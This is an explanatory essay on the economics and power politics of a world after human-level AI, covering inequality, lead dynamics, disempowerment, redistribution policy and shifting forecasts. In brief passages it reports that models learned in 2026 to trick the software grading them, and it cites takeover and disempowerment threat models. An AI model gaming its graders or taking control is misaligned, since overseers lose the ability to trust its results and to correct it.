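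People may not need much paid work to get most of its psychological benefits. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) followed more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that the risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% when people without paid work took a job of up to eight hours a week. Longer hours brought no further gain. A country with few jobs left could therefore try to divide the work so that many people each have a few hours. But the people in the study had jobs that somebody needed done, and work that a government invented to keep people busy might not have the same effect.

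## Who would hold wealth and power?

Sharing out a few hours of work a week might keep people occupied, but it wouldn't support them if nearly all income came from machines. Unless governments stepped in, that income would go mainly to the owners of chips, data centres and AI companies. Who would hold power is harder to predict. One company or country might gain a lead that nobody could challenge. If many AI systems competed instead, people could still lose their influence, because governments and firms would no longer need them.

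Wealth is already distributed much less equally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. There is no limit to how many shares a person can own, whereas each person has only their own labor to sell.

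Inequality would therefore rise even if nobody's holdings changed. Suppose the richest tenth receive 30% of all pay and 70% of capital income. With a labour share of 60%, they get 46% of total income. If the labour share falls to 10%, they get 66%. Growiec and colleagues expect computing and robots to be the scarcest inputs in a fully automated economy, so most of the income would eventually go to their owners.

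### How a short lead could grow

The value of a lead depends on how capability grows. The table uses the growth equation for an intelligence explosion, dA/dt = k × A^r, again with A = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year. It shows how many times more capable a leader is than a rival that follows the same path three months later.

| Years since the leader started | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
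| 1 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| 3.25 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 102 |

If growth is exponential (r = 1), a rival that starts three months behind stays 22% behind forever. If growth is faster than exponential (r = 1.3), the same three-month lead hardly matters at first but later becomes overwhelming.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. Rival projects in past technology races were often a few months to a few years apart. If the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before the runner-up began. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and at intermediate speeds either outcome is possible.

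A monopoly on a powerful weapon has not always led to domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might hesitate less than a human government, which has to worry about internal disagreement and the risk of failure.

The leading developers are currently close together. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were about equal on Epoch AI's general index, though Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's office tasks. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a company 3.6 months behind the leader has models that can complete tasks half as long. A lead of that size is a commercial advantage, but it is nowhere near enough to dominate the world.

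These comparisons cover only released models, and a decisive lead would probably appear first in unreleased ones. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and its rivals are not, its lead would grow each year by what used to be a year's progress. The near-tie in November is some evidence that OpenAI has kept up.

### What could hold a leader back

Much of an AI company's lead consists of files and ideas, which are easy to copy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a thief who steals a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it, and the copy goes out of date. If a new generation of AI arrived every week, a model stolen a month ago would be four generations behind.

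Open-weight models limit a leader in a similar way. The best ones trail the leading systems by a year or less, so nobody can monopolise a given ability for long. They would limit a leader much less during an explosion. With r at 1.3, a developer a year behind would face a leader 3.3 times as capable after one year and about 100 times as capable after three.

Shared suppliers may be a stronger restraint. Chip makers and cloud companies earn more by serving several AI developers than by helping one destroy the others, and they could refuse to sell more chips to a dangerous leading developer. But this would give the suppliers great power, and some, such as Google, also build leading models.

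Rival countries would respond too, because a superintelligence might find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. They also discuss whether a country that was falling behind would attack its rival's data centres, but they have doubts because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Still, a government that expected to lose its deterrent might take enormous risks to keep it, so the fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage could start a war even if no such advantage was possible.

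Bostrom's scenario is most plausible if software alone drives the explosion, because suppliers and rivals would then have the least time to notice and react.

### Losing influence without a winner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if no AI system ever seized power. Societies serve their members partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because societies depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, firms need workers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. AI could gradually take over each of these roles, and Kulveit and colleagues think this would weaken both kinds of influence.

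People's loss of power in one area would speed up losses in the others. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have a reason to listen to them more than to ordinary voters. The companies could also pay for AI-written campaigns that change what voters want, and those voters might then accept looser rules that let AI take over more of the economy.

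Competition between AI systems gives little protection against people losing control, because it is one reason they hand decisions to AI. A bank that has a person approve each loan may take a day, while its rival takes a second. An army that waits for human orders may lose to one that doesn't. Even if thousands of owners all preferred to keep people in charge, none might be able to do so alone without falling behind competitors.

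Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment seems much more likely to come first, and people might not object to it until it was hard to reverse.

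In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would be so passive. He objects that the account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. In practice, people who feel threatened organise and fight back, and their opponents organise as well. He thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The upheaval could slow AI down or change its direction, but it could also be violent.

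The American votes against data centres suggest that he is right about the early stages. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A general strike would achieve little in a country where machines ran the trains and power stations. The objection is therefore weaker for later stages, unless early resistance produces lasting laws.

People with trustworthy AI advisers might also see the danger coming more clearly than any earlier society could. That would help with problems people overlook, but it would help less with the bank and the army, because the people who control them may already understand what they are giving up.

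### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on the incentives of people who already have power. They start with a large company where AI does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year. The company first stops hiring juniors. As AI improves, the company dismisses its existing juniors and then its managers, until only the top executives remain. A few boards might eventually replace the executives too. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" and admit that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow it down.

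Once this happened across the economy, they argue, states and companies would have little reason to care about ordinary people. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on someone's education, which raises the person's pay by $2,000 a year for 40 years. At a 30% tax rate, the government gets back $24,000. If AI reduces the rise in pay to $500 a year, the government gets back only $6,000. A government that cared only about revenue would stop paying for the education.

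Drago and Laine compare such a government to the rulers of countries rich in natural resources, who can neglect their citizens because their money comes from those resources. The comparison fits some oil states well, such as Equatorial Guinea, where oil made the ruling family rich while much of the population stayed poor. Other resource-rich countries had very different experiences.

Norway and Botswana suggest that a valuable resource doesn't have to ruin a country whose institutions can control the income from it. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969, after more than half a century as a full democracy. It taxes oil profits at 78%, puts the state's oil income into a public fund, and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year. Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world when it found diamonds soon after independence, and it has held competitive elections ever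 since.

Norway offers limited reassurance, however, because its government still depends on its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so the government has a strong interest in their health and education. The Gulf monarchies are a closer match to a world after AGI. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and citizens are only about a tenth of the population. The rulers give citizens generous benefits but allow no political parties, so citizens live comfortably without political power, which resembles relative disempowerment.

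Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes bad government. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period, in some cases back to 1800, and found that becoming more dependent on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Many oil states may have had weak institutions before they had oil.

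Pensioners are another problem for the theory. Rich democracies don't need their work, yet spend more on them than on almost any other group. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to become pensioners themselves. This shows that political rights can protect people who are no longer economically useful, at least while those rights are secure.

The danger could be greater with AI than with oil, because an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas AI might do their job too. But AI could also make it much easier to provide for everyone. If output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of it. So the resource curse is a good reason to expect people to lose bargaining power, but a weaker reason to expect them to become poor.

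### Countries that own neither models nor chips

Most countries have no leading AI company and make no advanced chips. Growiec and colleagues point out that income that goes to foreign owners of AI affects inequality within such a country in the same way as income that goes to an autonomous AI, because residents receive neither.

How much such a country would lose depends on what it pays for AI. Suppose a firm uses AI to replace a worker who costs $40,000 a year. If competition among foreign suppliers brings the price of the AI down to $5,000, the other $35,000 stays in the country as profit or lower prices. The worker is worse off, but the government could tax the gain to compensate them. If a single supplier can charge $35,000, nearly all the gain goes abroad. Competition among AI companies, including those that publish open-weight models, may therefore matter more to these countries than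 owning an AI company themselves.

Countries that depend on exporting services face a harder problem. If foreign clients replace a call centre in Manila with AI, the savings appear in the clients' countries, where the Philippine government can't tax them.

A token tax works without local ownership. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging for the use of AI models at the point of sale, so a country could collect the tax from a foreign company's local customers. On its own, the tax would raise too little. A 20% tax on the $5,000 service brings in $1,000, far less than the $12,000 in tax the worker used to pay, and falling AI prices would reduce it further. The country would also have to tax the firm's higher profits.

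*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests a larger package that combines a levy on the value AI produces, a robot tax, a wealth tax, and a policy of building data centres at home. In the simulation, using all four raises the most revenue but still leaves foreigners with about half of the capital stock. A country can therefore reduce its dependence considerably but not end it. Local data centres would give it something to tax, but it would still have to buy the chips.

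### Which economic policies would last?

Governments have to choose policies before they know which scenario they are in. *Economic Policy for AGI*, by two economists at Google DeepMind (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), evaluates eleven policies on whether they would improve people's welfare and resilience, give them agency and democratic power, be feasible, and work across different scenarios. Democratic power is an important criterion because a policy can make people better off while leaving them with little political power, as in the Gulf monarchies.

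Another Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated method with several AI agents to assess 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, with support for particular industries. Such an assessment can show whether a policy suits many situations in theory, but not how people would respond to it.

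A negative income tax pays people whose income is below some level. For example, a government might guarantee $12,000 a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no income gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets a $7,000 payment, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. The policy costs little while most people have good jobs and automatically becomes close to a basic income if few do.

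This version would still need a source of money. If 100 million people had no income, it would cost $1.2 trillion a year, just when taxes on pay were bringing in less. In a Brookings Institution paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe how the tax base shrinks as labour's share of income falls. They recommend taxing economic rents, the part of a return above the minimum needed to attract the investment. If investors would build a data centre for a return of 8% a year and it earns 20%, the other 12 percentage points are rent, and taxing them would not discourage investors from building it.

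Norway could tax oil heavily because much of the profit was economic rent and the oil couldn't move. AI companies are harder to tax because they can move profits and build data centres elsewhere. It is also hard to tell rent from the reward for a risky investment, since a company that earns 20% on one successful model may have lost money on three others. An agreement between the main countries would make high taxes easier to collect.

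Some economists want to tax automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which firms replace too many workers because each firm ignores the harm to the others. Suppose one of ten firms saves $10,000 by replacing a worker, and the worker's lost spending costs the ten firms $1,500 each. The firm that automates gains $8,500, but the other nine lose a total of $13,500. If all ten firms do this, each ends up worse off.

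In this model, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. A basic income helps people who lose their jobs, but neither it nor a tax on capital income changes what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. Retraining and giving workers shares help somewhat. The argument depends on the lost spending not coming back. If customers spend what they save from lower prices on other things, or owners spend their profits, much of the harm disappears, and the tax would mainly delay cheaper goods. The tax seems better suited to a sudden wave of layoffs than to a permanent change.

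The table compares the main remedies in three situations. The judgements follow from the arguments above and are not ratings by Jacobs and Imas.

| | Most people still work | Few people work | Foreigners own the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps some workers | Little use | Helps while jobs last |
| Negative income tax, funded by taxes on pay | Works well | Runs out of money | Revenue shrinks as jobs go |
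| Basic income, funded by taxes on capital | Works, but costs more than necessary | Works well | Hard to fund |
| Shares in AI and computing | Modest income | Works well | Works if the shares are in foreign companies |
| Tax on AI use | Raises little | Helps, but falls as AI gets cheaper | Easy to collect, but too small alone |

No single remedy does well in every column. A negative income tax would cover the first two if its funding shifted from taxes on pay to taxes on capital as labour's share of income fell, and foreign shares would help with the third. Growiec and colleagues also favour either a basic income funded by capital taxes or giving everyone capital directly, which they call universal basic capital.

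### Who should own the shares?

*Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho, compares proposals for distributing the gains and treats how governments raise the money as a separate question. Much depends on who controls the capital afterwards. A government could hold it in a public fund, as Norway does, or give each person a stake.

A fund also takes time to build. If a government collects $1,000 per person each year, it can pay that out immediately. If it instead invests the money at 5% above inflation for 20 years, it will have about $33,000 per person, enough to provide about $1,650 a year without further taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that paying out the revenue reduces inequality most in the near term, while saving it brings more of the economy back into domestic ownership.

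A public fund makes a government less dependent on its citizens, which is the condition Drago and Laine fear. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit. Personal shares would be harder for a government to withhold, but people can sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group came to own much of the country's industry. A stake that people can't sell and a government can't easily take back would avoid both problems, though people who urgently needed money would resent the restriction.

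### Checks, access and timing

Income alone wouldn't give people power. Drago and Laine propose three remedies: protect the world against AI catastrophes without centralising control, spread AI among ordinary people, and strengthen democratic institutions. They want developers to focus first on AI that makes people more useful, and later on AI that answers to individual users.

Broad access to AI would help people get advice, organise politically and check what governments tell them. Regulating AI as a utility could guarantee that access, but access wouldn't give people much income. If everyone can run the same translation agent, the price of translation falls to the cost of the computing, and the profit goes to whoever owns the chips.

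AI systems could also check other AI systems, as supporters of institutional alignment propose. This would make it harder for one flawed system to do great damage, but it would spread power only if the systems doing the checking answered to different people. A company that owned both sets of systems would be as powerful as before. A court, a union and an opposition party could each challenge a government's AI systems if they had their own.

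Many of these measures need approval from people who might lose by them, so they would be easier to pass while workers and voters still have influence, and governments may not have long to act. RAND, an American research organisation, ran 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026 in which people from government, business and civil society responded to imaginary AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in nearly every game warned that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets. Warnings made in an exercise don't show how likely such a crisis is, but these suggest that governments have no plan ready.

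Governments could write laws now that take effect only if needed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches policies to levels of unemployment. At 10% unemployment, the company proposes expanding unemployment insurance and helping the worst-hit industries. At unprecedented levels, it suggests considering a basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership, though it is less certain about these. Anthropic has an interest in delaying the expensive measures because it is one of the companies that would have to pay for them. The unemployment rate is also a poor trigger for these measures, because people could keep their jobs while most new income went to capital. A law triggered by a fall in labour's share of income would respond sooner.

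## Could several of these futures arrive together or in turn?

Most accounts of what follows human-level AI could be true together, because they describe different parts of one process. Some could also follow one another, and a few versions exclude each other. The order of events matters as well as their speed. For example, a law triggered by unemployment is useful only if jobs disappear before AI becomes too powerful to regulate.

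### Where the accounts conflict

The intelligence-explosion and normal-technology accounts could both be right, since a laboratory could make ten years of progress in one year while courts and hospitals hardly changed. They conflict only if AI must be widely used before it can improve, either because some skills can be learned only on the job or because customers have to pay for the next generation of chips.

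The utility account conflicts more with an intelligence explosion inside a single company, because that company could keep its best models for itself. Even then, older abilities would stay cheap, since nobody can take back an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The distributed account fits easily with the utility account, because a society of agents can run on rented models. Only the version in which people remain essential members of the team conflicts with an intelligence explosion, because people probably couldn't keep up.

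### How progress on one route helps the others

Genewein and colleagues think progress on any of their four routes from AGI to ASI (scale, new methods, collectives and self-improvement) may speed up progress on the others. For example, a company with more computing power can run more agents, which can look for new methods. If they found a method that learns from less data, the company could get more out of the same chips.

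If one route fails, developers can also shift their effort to another. If making models larger stopped improving them, companies would invest more in new methods, and even AI below human level could help with that research. If single models stalled near human level, companies could still run millions of copies and organise them into something more capable.

Genewein and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of self-improvement, by analogy with human evolution. The "genetic" kind changes an AI system's code or chips. The "memetic" kind builds up tools, proofs, notes and training data that save later systems work. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. In the "cooperative" kind, specialisation frees resources that the group can reinvest. They give the example of Einstein, who even with plenty of textbooks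 could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food.

In the memetic kind, cheap services can lead to an explosion. When millions of customers give a model hard problems, it sometimes uses extra computing power to reach answers it could not have given immediately. Its developer can then train the next model on the best of those answers. The cooperative kind may be weaker, because today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and much less from real specialisation.

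Having four routes makes ASI more likely, but by less than if the routes were independent, because they share an obstacle. On every route, somebody has to be able to tell whether a system has improved, and nobody knows how to measure general ability far above the human level. Suppose each route has a 30% chance of success. If the chances are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one route succeeds. If instead there is a 50% chance that the measurement problem makes all four fail, and each otherwise has an independent 60% chance, each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 49%.

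### A combined path

In one plausible sequence, software firms and other quick adopters buy cheap AI services, and the revenue pays for more chips. AI companies then put teams of agents to work on their own research, and AI capabilities improve faster. Most other institutions continue to adopt AI at their usual speed.

The table follows a hospital that takes three years to approve any new system. It assumes that AI progresses at its ordinary pace for two years and that the pace then doubles every year.

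| Year | Pace of progress | Total progress, in ordinary years | How far behind the hospital is, in ordinary years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

The hospital is no slower in year five than in year one, yet its systems are almost five times as far behind. Cutting the approval time to one year would still leave it eight years behind. Faster procedures would help, but no realistic reform would let the hospital keep up with that pace for long.

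The path could fail if the quick adopters didn't bring in enough revenue to fund the next generation of chips. Success could also end the period of cheap AI, because a company short of chips has to choose between selling AI and using it for research, and research becomes the better use as AI gets better at it. Customers might then find the newest models scarce and expensive just as progress accelerated, while older ones kept getting cheaper.

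Late 2026 looks a lot like year three. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and most firms still report that AI has had no effect on their productivity. Year four may not follow, because the pace of improvement has doubled once at one company and may not double again.

### Would the world change before an explosion?

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible orders of events. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough starts rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents speed up growth and research in many fields, and people learn by trial and error to manage the agents before the explosion begins. On the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

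Each order favours different preparation:

| What comes first | What to prepare now |
|---|---|
| Silent explosion | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown to gain time |
| Turbocharged economy | Legal and technical rules for AI agents, and protection for the balance of power between people |
| Better (or worse) collective thinking | Ambitious plans for cooperation, tests of which AI advisers are trustworthy, and defences against those that mislead |

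Someone who expects a silent explosion can assume that today's governments and agencies will still be in place when it comes. On the other two paths, different people may be in power, or those in power may make decisions very differently.

Forethought is unconvinced by the argument for preparing only for the silent path. The argument is that so few people would be ready for this path that each extra person's work would count for more, and that AGI might arrive too soon for anything else to change first. But technologies rarely improve in one large jump, and today's AI already seems close to being able to change a good deal. Later problems will also have more people and far more AI labour working on them, while only people alive now can work on the earliest ones.

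Forethought also suggests changing the order, for instance by speeding up AI that helps people coordinate. This is hard because one general model now does most jobs, so a model that gives ministers better advice is probably a better AI researcher too. Funding products and training that help governments use existing models would be safer, since this needn't make the models more capable.

Events in 2026 don't fit any of the three paths neatly. AI research sped up before AI had much effect on economic output, as on the silent path. But this didn't go unnoticed. METR examined Anthropic and published some of its findings, and American voters were already rejecting data centres. If an explosion followed soon, governments would have had a warning, but they would have little experience of managing agents and none of the extra wealth that a turbocharged economy would bring.

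### Is there a middle ground?

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural limit or people stop it, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds and self-replicating space probes. He was writing for animal-welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AI to solve the technical problems of growing meat without animals while farm lobbies and food regulators carry on as before.

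Whether the growth equation allows a middle ground depends mostly on r, the strength of the feedback. With r above 1, any middle period is short. With r at 0.8, progress neither stops nor explodes. Capability rises 243-fold in ten years, but the yearly increase falls from about 150% in the first year to 38% in the eleventh. Dickens could call this a slowdown, but his first future would then include worlds that have changed enormously.

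The slow future would be unfamiliar, because it would include them even if the best models stopped improving. The price of existing abilities would keep falling, and firms would have years of reorganising to do.

His other future may also arrive less abruptly than he expects. He thinks that even if AI stopped at the level of a person in the top 1%, unemployment would be close to 100%. His prediction leaves out scarce computing power, laws that require a human professional, and customers who want to deal with a person, any of which could keep unemployment well below that level for years.

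The commenter titotal objected that the essay assumes superintelligence would soon build every technology anyone has imagined. Someone in 1965, titotal argued, would have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in every pocket and no human spaceflight beyond the Moon. Dickens replied that it is reasonable to find AI too unpredictable to plan around, but that he was criticizing the narrower belief that AI will transform technology and leave the rest of society unchanged.

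That narrower criticism is right about the long run. A forecast for 2050 that combines superhuman AI with the food regulations of 2026 needs an explanation of why nobody changed them. For the first two or three years after AGI, though, the best guess is probably that most laws stay the same.

### Five scenarios and their early dates

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, sorts possible futures by whether automated research leads quickly to general-purpose agents or progress levels off into narrower products, and by whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or many compete. CFG's *The future of AI* develops five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and gives each two endings.

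The Plateau scenario, which begins in mid-2025, makes enough dated claims to check:

| Claim | What has happened |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025, one European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders | The leading models are still American |
| By mid-2026, coding agents are routine in software teams | Broadly right |
| In 2026, models learn to trick the software that grades them | Right |
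| By late 2026, good models run on phones and laptops | Partly right: open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leaders |
| By late 2026, shortages of data and money have made progress level off | Wrong: progress has sped up, and demand for chips exceeds supply |

CFG was right that models would cheat their graders, but so far it has been wrong about the consequences, because companies have kept improving the models anyway. A plateau could still come later. In the scenario, a leading company makes a last attempt in early 2027, using five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. In one ending, the result is disappointing, investors pull out, and AI ends up as a useful everyday tool. In the other, the attempt succeeds, and an open-weight rival catches up within four months. By the end of 2027, a group of researchers has removed the rival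 model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

In CFG's Big AI scenario, a few firms come to dominate by selling capable agents that still need human oversight, which resembles the present market fairly well. But public scepticism also fades by 2026 in the scenario, and the votes on data centres contradict that.

The two main questions leave out how quickly institutions adopt AI. The grid therefore has no separate place for a future in which research moves very fast but hospitals adopt AI very slowly, even though we may already be in that future.

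### What forecasters expect

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in 2026, most of them after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's views are the easiest to track because it publishes regular updates.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in the year they then considered most likely, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the explosion would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

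In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier.

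The large change came in November. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a company would rather have its AI researchers alone than the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That would still fall short of ASI, which has to beat whole organisations of experts.

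They reached these dates by several methods. One version of their main model gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while a simple projection of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. The methods are less independent than they seem, because most use recent data about Anthropic, and the February date comes from keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates will shift later together.

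*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's findings. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics.

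The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ended before METR's assessment, gave only a 14% chance that AI would surpass people at most tasks, including physical ones, by 2030.

Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that the public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months usually took six to 18. But 18 months is a short record, and it mostly concerns what AI can do. We can learn much less from it about when AI will change the economy, where the cautious forecasts have done better so far.

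The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and 25% by 2028. Such a restriction might not slow research. If the company could still use the model internally, its research would speed up while the public saw less of what AI could do, making a silent explosion more likely.

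### What scenarios add to dates

Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2029 may need opposite plans, because one expects mass unemployment first and the other expects almost nothing to change until the last few months. This difference is clear only if they describe the scenario they expect as well as the date.

Scenarios are also useful for testing policies. A basic income that starts when unemployment reaches 10% would work in a turbocharged economy. In a silent explosion it would not start in time, because most people would still have jobs when superintelligence arrived. A duty on AI companies to report how fast their research is accelerating would help in both cases.

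Scenarios can be checked early, too. A forecast of superintelligence in 2029 is hard to score before then, but *AI 2027* and CFG's Plateau both made claims that people could grade within a year. A scenario can also get the mechanism right and the speed wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of *AI 2027*'s descriptive predictions were on schedule, although progress was behind its quantitative predictions.

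Each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers easily forget this. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

Conditional forecasts avoid some of this problem by giving probabilities within a few broad scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how much of the total risk of a global catastrophe comes from AI. The median answer was 67% if AI progresses rapidly and about 30% if it progresses slowly. A government could assess its own plans the same way, for example by asking how likely its unemployment system is to cope in each scenario, without first deciding which one to expect.
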